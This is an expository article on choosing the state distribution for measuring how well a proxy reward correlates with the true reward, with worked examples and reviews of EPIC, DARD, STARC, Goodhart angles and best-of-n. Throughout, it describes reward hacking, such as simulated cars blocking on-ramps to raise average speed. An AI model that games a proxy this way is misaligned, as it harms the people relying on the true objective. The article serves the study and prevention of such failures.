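# Which state distribution to use when measuring how well a proxy reward correlates with the true reward

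## Why a correlation between two rewards depends on the states sampled

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. At each step the system, or agent, is in some state and takes an action, which brings a numerical reward and leads to a new state. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward it receives over time. The rule that assigns the rewards is called the reward function. For a board game, it can assign 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

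For most tasks outside games, nobody can write down the reward function exactly. As Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan point out in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a reward for a self-driving car would have to balance arrival time, passenger comfort and traffic law, some of which are hard to measure. The *true reward* expresses what the designer wants, but it is usually unavailable or hard to evaluate, so training optimizes a *proxy reward* instead.

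One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy is their average speed. When everyone drives as people normally do, the two rewards are correlated, because faster traffic means shorter commutes. Training on average speed produced autonomous cars that blocked the highway on-ramps. Average speed rose because traffic on the highway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps stood still and their commutes grew without limit.

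People often summarise the quality of a proxy by its correlation with the true reward. In the traffic case, that correlation is clearly positive over the states that human drivers produce, but there is no reason to expect the same over states with blocked ramps. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) point out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the distribution of states a policy visits determines the correlation. Two people can correctly calculate the correlation between the same two reward functions and get +0.8 and −0.9 because they sampled different states.

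### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy in an environment produces a sequence of states and actions, a *trajectory*. To score a policy, add up the rewards along its trajectories, counting later rewards for less by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and average over chance. Laidlaw and colleagues also multiply by 1 − γ, which gives the (normalized) *return* of a policy π under a reward function R:

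J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action, s₁ and a₁ are the next, and E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The factor 1 − γ is included for convenience. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), it makes the weights on the steps add up to one, so the return is a weighted average of single rewards.

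The same weights can go to places instead of times. The *occupancy measure* of a policy, μ(s, a), is the total discounted weight of all the steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

These weights also add up to one, so μ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Now take the formula for the return and collect its terms by state-action pair rather than by time step. Every visit to a given pair earns the same R(s, a), and the total weight on those visits is μ(s, a). Hence

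J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a).

A policy's discounted return, normalized by multiplying by 1 − γ, is the mean reward under its occupancy measure. For example, suppose γ = ½ and an agent starts in a state with reward 0, then moves to a state with reward 4 and stays there. The first step has weight ½ and all later steps together have weight ½, so the normalized return is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2.

If a reward depends only on the state, as in the example below, the distribution needs to cover states but not actions.

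Training changes the policy, and so it changes μ. μ can change a lot even when the policy's actions in each state barely change. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues compared two policies that chose similar insulin doses in any given state. One tended to give slightly less because the proxy penalized the cost of insulin. These small shortfalls accumulated, and that policy's patients spent their time at glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Comparing the two policies' actions state by state would not have revealed most of this difference.

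### Correlation under a named distribution

Write P for the proxy reward, T for the true reward, and d for the *measurement distribution*, which is the distribution over states or state-action pairs that someone uses to compute the correlation. The Pearson correlation is

ρ = E[ (P − mean of P) × (T − mean of T) ] / (σP × σT)

where σP and σT are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The numerator, the covariance, is positive if the proxy tends to be above its own average where the true reward is above its own. Dividing by the standard deviations puts the result between −1 and +1.

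In the correlation formula, the outer average, both means and both standard deviations are all computed under d, though the usual notation tends to hide this. Changing d can therefore change all five quantities. When d is the occupancy measure of a policy, the two means are that policy's returns under the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues write their definition this way for the case of a base policy.

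Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change ρ, and in the discounted setting used here it does not change which policies are best either. This makes correlation well suited to comparing rewards, so *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses it to define the *Pearson distance*, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 at perfect correlation, about 0.71 at no correlation and 1 at perfect anticorrelation. The same invariance means that ρ does not measure the level of either reward, so the two rewards can have a correlation of +1 across the states a policy visits even if all of those states are terrible.

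### An example with six states

This example uses an environment with six states. In five of them the proxy roughly tracks the true reward, though it gets the order wrong within two neighbouring pairs. The sixth is an exploit, where the proxy reward is higher than in any other state but the true reward is very low. The example ignores how an agent moves between states and takes four distributions over them as given.

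| State | Proxy | True | Uniform | Base policy | Expert | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 20% | 0 | 2% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 20% | 0 | 2% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1/6 | 20% | 0 | 2% |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1/6 | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| E | 4 | 3 | 1/6 | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| Exploit | 8 | −6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The *base policy* is the policy in place before anyone optimizes the proxy, such as typical human driving or a language model before it is trained on the proxy. The *expert distribution* is the distribution of states that skilled agents visit in demonstrations. The *optimized policy* is the policy that results from training on the proxy.

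Under the base policy, both rewards have mean (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2. In states A to E, the proxy deviates from its mean by −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, and the true reward by −2, 0, −1, +2 and +1. The products of these deviations are 4, 0, 0, 2 and 2, which average 1.6. The squared deviations of each reward average 10/5 = 2, so each standard deviation is √2. The correlation is therefore 1.6/(√2 × √2) = +0.80.

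Under uniform weights, the exploit counts as much as any other state. The mean proxy reward is 18/6 = 3 and the mean true reward is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The average product of the two rewards is (0 + 2 + 2 + 12 + 12 − 48)/6 ≈ −3.33, and subtracting the product of the means, 2, leaves a covariance of −5.33. The variances are 6.67 and 10.56, so the standard deviations are 2.58 and 3.25, and the correlation is −5.33/(2.58 × 3.25) ≈ −0.64. The proxy tracks the true reward well on the other five states, so the exploit alone makes the correlation negative.

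The remaining rows follow in the same way.

| Measurement distribution | Mean proxy | Mean true | Covariance | σP | σT | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all six | 3.0 | 0.67 | −5.33 | 2.58 | 3.25 | −0.64 |
| Base policy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.41 | 1.41 | +0.80 |
| Expert | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Optimized policy, 90% on the exploit | 7.4 | −5.2 | −4.16 | 1.85 | 2.44 | −0.92 |
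| Always the exploit | 8.0 | −6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The proxy looks worst in the expert row, which comes from the distribution with the highest true return. The expert visits only D and E, whose rewards differ by one point, and the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. This mistake is small, but it alone determines the correlation because the expert visits no other states.

A policy that always picks the exploit gives no number at all, because both standard deviations are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. This is awkward, since a thorough optimizer in this environment would end up there. Its mean true reward of −6, against the base policy's 2, is perfectly well defined and describes the damage better than any correlation would. (A fall below the base policy's true return after optimizing a correlated proxy is what Laidlaw and colleagues call *reward hacking*.)

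It is worth asking how much weight the exploit needs before it matters. Let a policy land on the exploit with probability p and otherwise spread its time evenly over A to E. The correlation works out as

ρ = (1.6 − 48p) / √((2 + 36p)(2 + 64p)).

At p = 0 the correlation is +0.80, the base policy's value. It falls to 0.76 when p is one visit in a thousand, to 0.45 at one in a hundred, and to exactly zero at one in thirty, beyond which it is negative. The uniform row corresponds to p = 1/6 and the optimized row to p = 90%. As p approaches 1, the correlation approaches about −0.93, and at p = 1 it is undefined.

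But if a state's weight is exactly zero, its rewards have no effect on the correlation. Suppose the true reward of the exploit changes from −6 to +10, making it the best state in the environment. The base policy's correlation is still +0.80, while the uniform one rises from −0.64 to +0.95. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) searches for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation under a reference policy, the paper's term for the base policy. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward at state-action pairs that this policy never visits, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad.

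### What counts as one observation

So far each observation has been a state. Other units are possible, and the choice of unit changes the correlation even if the policy stays fixed.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the correlation over single states, under a specified distribution. Its proxy reward is the score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, and its true reward is 1 for states in which the agent has achieved the task and 0 for all others. Laidlaw and colleagues use state-action pairs, which matters when the same state is harmless under one action and dangerous under another. Gleave and colleagues use transitions, which consist of a state, an action and the next state.

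One can also compute the correlation over whole trajectories, pairing each trajectory's total proxy reward with its total true reward. In the six-state example, take two episodes of two steps each, one through B and C and the other through D and E, and ignore discounting. Over the four states visited, the correlation is +0.6. Over the two episodes, it is +1, because the proxy's errors cancel within each episode: the proxy and true totals are both 3 for one episode and both 7 for the other. The trajectory correlation is more relevant if the agent cannot visit B without C. If the agent can learn to linger in one of them, the errors may no longer cancel, so the state correlation is a useful check for errors that don't show up in the totals.

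Variation in starting states can distort the correlation between episode totals. *Potential shaping* changes a reward at each step by adding the discounted "potential" of the next state and subtracting that of the current one, which leaves the best policies unchanged. Over a long episode, almost everything added cancels except the potential of the starting state. If starting states vary, this leftover term varies too, and Gleave and colleagues show that it can push the correlation to practically any value. In a toy task where a point moves along a line, they compared two rewards that are equivalent under shaping. The distance based on episode totals was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.37. Their own measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes the shaping before correlating the rewards over transitions, and it gave a distance of less than 0.001.

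How much the choice of policy affects the correlation can also depend on whether it is measured over episode totals or single transitions. In a maze task, the same team compared the true reward with one learned from preference comparisons. Their distances convert to a correlation between episode totals of about 0.999 on trajectories from a random policy and 0.74 on those from an expert. Over transitions, with the shaping removed, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.98. This is one learned reward in one small maze, so the sizes of these differences should not be taken as typical.

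The last option is to measure the correlation across policies, where each policy is a single point given by its proxy return and its true return. The measurement distribution is then a collection of policies. In the example, the base policy is at (2, 2) and the expert is at (3.5, 3.5), so the correlation across those two policies is +1, even though it is −1 across the states that the expert visits. Adding the optimized policy, at (7.4, −5.2), lowers the correlation across policies to −0.91.

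Pan and colleagues report experiments in which a higher proxy reward could go with a higher true reward within a policy's own trajectories, but with a lower one from one policy to the next. They trained agents in four environments on nine flawed proxies and estimated the correlation within a policy from 30 trajectories. It was positive in most cases and negative in only one environment, a highway merge in which average velocity stood in for commute time. But for five of the nine proxies, the true return dropped as they trained larger, more capable models on the proxy.

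Some of these distinctions disappear for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then optimize a language model against it. They usually treat the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action, so an episode lasts one step and a state-action pair is a whole trajectory. The distinctions apply again when a model works over many turns or uses tools.

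### How far one distribution is from another

A correlation under the base policy is of interest mainly for what it implies about some other policy, so it helps to have a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The one that recurs in this literature is the *chi-squared divergence*. For a distribution μ measured against ν it is

χ²(μ‖ν) = Σ (μ(x) − ν(x))² / ν(x) = Σ μ(x)² / ν(x) − 1.

It is zero when μ and ν are equal. It is large when μ puts weight where ν puts little, because ν(x) is in the denominator, and infinite when μ puts weight on any x where ν(x) is zero.

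The expert in the example has χ² = 0.25/0.2 + 0.25/0.2 − 1 = 1.5 measured against the base policy. The optimized policy's χ² against the base policy is infinite because the base policy never visits the exploit. If one in a hundred of the base policy's visits were to the exploit, χ² would be about 80, and at one in a thousand it would be about 809. The optimized policy's χ² against the uniform distribution is only 3.9. *Coverage* is the usual word for the extent to which a distribution gives weight to the states that another policy visits.

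The ratio L = μ/ν connects the divergence to correlation. Liu and colleagues show that any average under μ equals an average under ν with each state weighted by L. The expert visits D and E 2.5 times as often as the base policy does and never visits the other states, so we can calculate its true return by reweighting the base policy's visits: 0.2 × 2.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 = 3.5. This calculation fails for the optimized policy because its ratio at the exploit is 0.9 divided by zero.

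The chi-squared divergence is the variance of L under ν. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from ν to μ therefore shifts the mean of any reward by at most its standard deviation under ν times √χ². For the true reward, the bound on the shift from base policy to expert is √2 × √1.5 ≈ 1.73, and the actual shift is 1.5. Standard deviations and correlations under ν are the quantities one has measured, so a bound of this form is about the best one could hope for. However, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that chi-squared divergence appears because it is the mathematical counterpart of squared error, and that there is no prior reason to prefer it if one starts from a different notion of a good reward model.

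### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* optimizes a proxy without training. It draws n outputs from a base policy (for a language model, n responses to one prompt), scores each with the proxy reward and keeps the one with the highest score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this leaves the model unchanged. The selected outputs still have a new distribution, which one can compare with the base policy's like any other.

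Best-of-n is useful for thinking about measurement because it is easy to calculate how likely it is to reach a given state. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, observes that it returns only what the base policy can already produce, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on n and the exploit's probability under the base policy. In the six-state example, if the base policy never visits the exploit, best-of-n never will either, and with many draws it converges on state E, which has a true reward of 3, compared with the base policy's average of 2. If the base policy instead visits the exploit with a probability of 1%, best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the n draws, because it has the highest proxy score. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 15% for n = 16, 63% for n = 100 and 90% for n = 230. At n = 230, selection alone puts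 as much weight on the exploit as the optimized policy in the table does.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of distance, is the average of the logarithm of the ratio L under the new distribution. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues. From n = 16 to n = 230 this bound grows less than threefold, from 1.8 to 4.4, while the exploit's share of the outputs grows about sixfold.

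Even when the scores are right, the base policy still limits what selection can achieve. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that, with enough draws, best-of-n comes close to the performance of a chosen target policy, up to an error that depends on how well the base model covers that target. It also proves that without good coverage, best-of-n falls short for at least one reward function.

### What each choice assumes about training

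All the correlations in the example are correct, but none of them contains any information about which states an optimizer will reach. That information has to come from an assumption, which depends on which of the four measurement distributions is used.

Measuring under uniform or broad coverage assumes that training could lead almost anywhere, so leaving out any state in advance is a risk. Measuring under a base policy assumes that the trained policy will stay mostly in states the base policy already visits, either because the optimization is mild or because a penalty keeps it there. Measuring on expert demonstrations assumes that training will end in behaviour much like the expert's, where the proxy mainly needs to distinguish good states from slightly better ones. Measuring under the optimized policy requires a finished training run, and the result is informative about the next run only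 if that run ends up in much the same states.

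## The case for uniform or broad coverage

A designer who doesn't know where training will take the policy has a reason to spread the measurement evenly over everything the agent might do. An exploit that ordinary behaviour never reaches then affects the measured correlation from the start, as it did under uniform weights in the six-state example.

The environment may also change after training. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing the two rewards in all three states would have exposed the mistake in advance.

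Their gridworld example illustrates the same point with numbers. Two reward functions on a 3 × 3 grid have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy under one of them takes a detour to avoid a low-reward "cliff", while the best policy under the other does not. With uniform coverage of states and actions, the distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Watching trained agents on the grid would reveal no difference between the rewards if the agents never slipped.

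### How EPIC compares two rewards

EPIC's first step, *canonicalisation*, removes potential shaping. The canonical form of a reward R for a transition from s to s′ under action a is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′) ].

S and S′ are drawn independently from a chosen distribution over states, and A is drawn from a chosen distribution over actions. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The average reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the −Φ(s) from shaping. The average reward for leaving s′ contains −Φ(s′), so adding γ times that average cancels γΦ(s′). The last term is a constant that cancels what remains.

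For example, an environment might have two states X and Y, a reward of zero everywhere, γ = ½, and potentials of 0 for X and 4 for Y. The shaped reward is then 0 for staying in X, 2 for moving from X to Y, −4 for moving back and −2 for staying in Y. With equal weights, the average reward is 1 for transitions that start in X, −3 for those that start in Y and −1 overall. The canonical reward for moving from X to Y is therefore 2 + ½ × (−3) − 1 − ½ × (−1) = 0, and the canonical rewards for the other three transitions are also zero.

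The second step computes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over a *coverage distribution* of transitions, which is the measurement distribution here. In large environments, researchers estimate both steps by sampling. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes using one batch of transitions for the correlation and another of states and actions for the averages. The procedure is fast because it doesn't require training a policy. On a simple task, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds with a reduced sample, while training policies on the rewards took over four hours.

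They also prove a bound on *regret*, the true return lost by following the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the true reward. Let K be a number large enough that K times the coverage distribution's probability of any transition is at least the probability that either of these two policies makes that transition at any given time step. Then

regret ≤ 16 K ‖T‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖T‖ measures the overall size of the true reward, and returns are plain discounted sums. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret, whichever of the two rewards one uses to score the policies.

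For uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the multiplier in front of ‖T‖ and D can be as large as 64 million, so the bound is useful only for distances very close to zero. If moves are deterministic, at most 400 of the 40,000 conceivable transitions can occur, and spreading the weight over only those cuts the multiplier to 640,000. The bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles the transitions of the two optimal policies, so broad coverage is a fallback in the theorem for a designer who cannot compute those policies.

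### EPIC under different coverage distributions

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the coverage distribution matters in their maze task, where the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They took transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. Of the five rewards they tested, four came from learning algorithms: regression on the true reward, preference comparisons, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. They designed the fifth, Mirage, to make the measurement fail. It is identical to the true reward except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

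The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, with the correlation in brackets. The last column gives the true return of policies trained on that reward. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 (0.997) | 0.034 (0.998) | 0.026 (0.999) | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 (0.99) | 0.100 (0.98) | 0.057 (0.99) | −5.6 |
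| AIRL, states only | 0.572 (0.35) | 0.520 (0.46) | 0.404 (0.67) | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 (−0.20) | 0.930 (−0.73) | 0.894 (−0.60) | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 (0.999) | 0.00005 (1.00) | 0.397 (0.68) | −30.4 |

The choice of distribution hardly matters for the learned rewards. Their order is the same in all three columns, and no distance changes by as much as a factor of two. Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards on random and expert transitions, yet policies trained on it do about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. It ranks among the failures only on the mixture. A definition that requires correlation under a base policy, like that of Laidlaw and colleagues, would count Mirage as a proxy if the base policy acted at random.

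Random actions cover the states unevenly because the agent seldom gets around the wall by chance, so most transitions come from one side of it. The 95% interval for Mirage's distance under random actions runs from 0.003 to 0.035, a tenfold range, probably because the estimate depends on how many of the rare visits to the mirage the sample includes.

The broadest distribution in the study wrongly ranked Mirage above regression, one of the two good rewards. In this test, the same team drew every component of the state and the next state independently from a normal distribution, ignoring whether the agent could move from one to the other. Mirage's distance was 0.00006, close to a perfect score, while regression's rose to 0.398. Most of the distribution's weight fell on transitions that no agent can make, and the draws presumably miss the mirage because it is so small.

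They advise aiming for "broad coverage over plausible transitions", and the mixture was their example. It worked because the expert policy took the agent past the wall and the random policy then made it stray. This is good evidence that a well-chosen broad distribution can find an exploit that two narrower ones miss, but it comes from one exploit in one maze. The mixture would also have missed a mirage in a corner that neither policy gets near.

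### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC's canonicalisation step draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions even if the coverage distribution contains only realistic ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis et al., 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward's training data contains no such event, so the reward's value there is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages that value into the comparison.

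Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of how the environment moves from state to state. It computes similar averages over the possible next states from s and from s′ instead of over independently drawn states. To test it, they built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones, so no agent could encounter the noise. In a task where an agent has to dodge bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true reward was 0.64, while the DARD distance was zero.

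On a simulated robot arm, EPIC with random actions also ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It assigned a distance of 0.165 to the reward learned from preferences and 0.182 to the one learned by regression, but policies trained on them earned true returns of 33 and 82, respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, though these differed proportionally much less than the returns.

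This requires DARD to assume that the environment will behave in much the same way at deployment, so it lacks EPIC's protection against changed dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as happens with a smooth reward and very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then obscures the real differences.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) asked what a distance between rewards would need in order to track the harm from optimizing the wrong one. They proposed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that removes a harmless difference that EPIC can leave in. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward gives 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another gives 5 in both. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, so the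 STARC distance between them is zero, while the EPIC distance can be positive. After removing such differences, STARC divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

Suppose the policy changes from π₁ to π₂ and its proxy return does not fall. For any STARC distance d, there is a constant U, which depends on the environment, such that

J(π₁, T) − J(π₂, T) ≤ U × (highest possible J under T − lowest possible J under T) × d(P, T).

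The bound covers every pair of policies, whereas the original EPIC theorem covers only optimal ones. It also measures the loss relative to the range of true returns that policies can attain. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC has no such bound, because a reward can be large even when the choice of policy barely changes the return. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large STARC distance means that some pair of policies has a large loss.

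The STARC paper tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version most similar to them. This is a real improvement, but EPIC and DARD used uniform coverage in environments small enough to make uniform coverage easy. In a continuous robot-arm task, where the STARC distance had to be estimated from samples, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still put the five rewards in the expected order.

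### The angle between two rewards

The guarantee for STARC has a geometric explanation. The occupancy measures of all policies form a many-sided solid in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. A policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure, so each reward defines a direction in which return rises fastest. Projecting a reward onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ removes the parts of the reward that don't affect which policy is better. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measure the angle between the two projected rewards. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

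This angle is closely related to a correlation under uniform weights. If the six states of the earlier example are six options in a single decision, the projection subtracts each reward's mean, and the cosine of the angle equals the uniform correlation of −0.64, so the angle is about 130 degrees. In an environment with many steps, the dynamics also affect the projection, but every state-action axis still has the same scale.

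Karwowski and colleagues use the picture to explain *Goodhart's law*, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training starts somewhere inside the solid and moves roughly in the direction of the proxy. As long as the angle is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path hits a face of the solid, it turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true return. Each later turn is another chance for the true return to fall, and a smaller initial angle makes a fall less likely.

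The experiments used grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with proxies that blended the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. Across 30,400 data points, the true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That share depends on the mix of proxies and environments, so it does not estimate how often a real proxy fails. But it suggests that quite large disagreements under uniform weights are often harmless.

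*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also derives a rule that uses the angle to stop training before the true return can fall. In the preprint's tests, the rule prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small. A designer who uses only the angle has to guard against the worst true reward at that angle, so training usually stops earlier than the actual true reward requires.

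### A proxy that holds up for every policy

The most extreme form of refusing to favour any region is to require that the proxy never mislead us about which of two policies is better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

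Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if every policy either always cleans a given room or never does, but it becomes hackable if policies can be random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first policy returns 1 under the proxy and the second 0.9, but their true returns are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

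Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because, when there is any angle between two reward directions, some small step from a point inside the solid of policies leads to another policy with a higher return under one reward and a lower return under the other.

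Every proxy worth using therefore fails the test unless it is already equivalent to the true reward, and failing doesn't show whether training would move between the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and assume nothing about the path that optimization takes. They also show that any finite set of policies allows a non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and proves a guarantee for just two policies: the one optimized on its repaired proxy and a reference policy. This guarantee is possible because it specifies which policies matter, which a designer in complete ignorance claimed was impossible.

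### How to count the states

A correlation avoids this all-or-nothing result, but it needs weights, and equal weights depend on what counts as one state. Suppose the simulator in the six-state example also records the colour of a light that affects neither the rewards nor what the agent can do. If the light has ten colours in the exploit state and one elsewhere, the exploit becomes ten states and the uniform correlation falls from −0.64 to about −0.89. If it has ten colours in each ordinary state and one in the exploit state, the correlation rises to about +0.22. With a thousand colours in each ordinary state, it reaches +0.79, nearly the base policy's +0.80.

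Continuous quantities have no natural count of states, so what counts as uniform depends on the variable chosen. Suppose a car's speed ranges from 0 to 40 metres per second. Sampling uniformly over speed puts half of the weight on speeds above 20. Sampling uniformly over kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, puts three quarters of the weight on those speeds. Neither choice is more neutral, and philosophers have long raised the same objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely.

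The STARC results reduce this problem somewhat. Skalse and colleagues prove that within a fixed finite environment, all STARC distances agree up to constant factors, even if they weight the transitions differently, as long as no weight is zero. So reweighting cannot reduce a real disagreement to a distance of exactly zero. But the constants can be enormous. In the six-state example, the Pearson distance is 0.97 with ten copies of the exploit and 0.62 with ten copies of each ordinary state, and either value would worry a designer. With a thousand copies of each ordinary state, the distance is 0.32 and gives almost no sign of the exploit.

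### Which states are possible

Many states that one can write down can never occur. For example, a simulator's state format may allow two cars to occupy the same space, and two reward functions may differ greatly in such states without any consequence.

The problem is worst for text. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A uniform sample would contain no readable sentence, so the correlation would describe only how the reward model scores gibberish. The sample would also be a poor way to find exploits. Some gibberish strings may well get very high scores, but a random sample has almost no chance of including them, just as the independently drawn states in the maze missed the mirage.

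Sampling uniformly over only reachable or plausible transitions answers the objection about impossible states. Gleave and colleagues recommend this, and Skalse and colleagues likewise begin by removing unreachable states. This is easy to do in a small simulator with known rules.

In other cases, the reply works only if someone can draw the boundary before training. Identifying the reachable states requires a model of the environment or policies that explore it well, and an optimizer may still reach states that both miss. "Plausible" is a riskier standard than "reachable" because it usually means plausible given past behaviour. A row of autonomous cars blocking an on-ramp is implausible given how people drive, but it is possible in the traffic simulator. Even with the right boundary, the designer still has to decide how to weight the states inside it.

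For language models, restricting the distribution to reachable states excludes almost nothing, because the model gives nearly every token some probability at every step. A useful restriction has to depend on which text is plausible, and the easiest way to estimate plausibility is with a language model. The designer can sample from that model more randomly than usual to get more variety, but the measurement distribution is then a broadened version of a base policy.

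## The case for expert demonstrations

If training succeeds, the policy will spend its time in roughly the states that skilled agents visit, so the proxy has to be right in those states. A car that drives well is nearly always in ordinary, safe traffic, where the proxy has to reward a smooth merge more than a slightly abrupt one. The proxy's ranking of two kinds of collision hardly matters, provided that both get a low reward.

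### Accuracy among the best responses

The most direct theoretical support comes from work on language models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study training that maximizes a proxy minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by e^(proxy/β), up to a normalizing constant, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. They put the true reward on a scale where the base policy's responses spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they consider proxies that merely rearrange these values. If g(u) is the true reward of a response with proxy score u, the trained policy's mean true reward is

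∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ( β (e^(1/β) − 1) ).

With β = 0.1, the responses with the top 10% of proxy scores get 63% of the weight in this average, and the bottom half get less than 1%. In their calculations, a proxy that identifies and orders the best 10% of responses soon comes close to the best attainable result, even if it misgrades all the others. A proxy that misgrades the best responses looks acceptable under light optimization but does very badly as optimization increases.

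They also tested the idea by training a small model against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that another model writes and checks. Refining the rubrics on a pair of responses from a strong model worked better than using a pair from a weaker one. On health questions, the trained model won 26.5% of comparisons with a fixed opponent when the pair came from the strong model and 22.4% when it came from the weaker one. Using four varied pairs of strong responses raised the win rate to 34.4%. They had the same model write the rubrics and judge the comparisons to rule out differences in taste, so the result is weak evidence of agreement with people.

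However, the weight in the formula depends on the proxy score, not on the true reward. Suppose a proxy is correct except that it swaps the best tenth of responses with the worst tenth, keeping the order within each. If an expert writes only responses from the best tenth, the correlation on those responses is +1. But with β = 0.1, the trained policy's mean true reward is 0.33, compared with 0.90 under a correct proxy and 0.5 for the base policy. The proxy has to be accurate among the responses it scores highly. Those are expert responses only if the proxy also ranks expert responses above all others, which a correlation within expert data cannot show.

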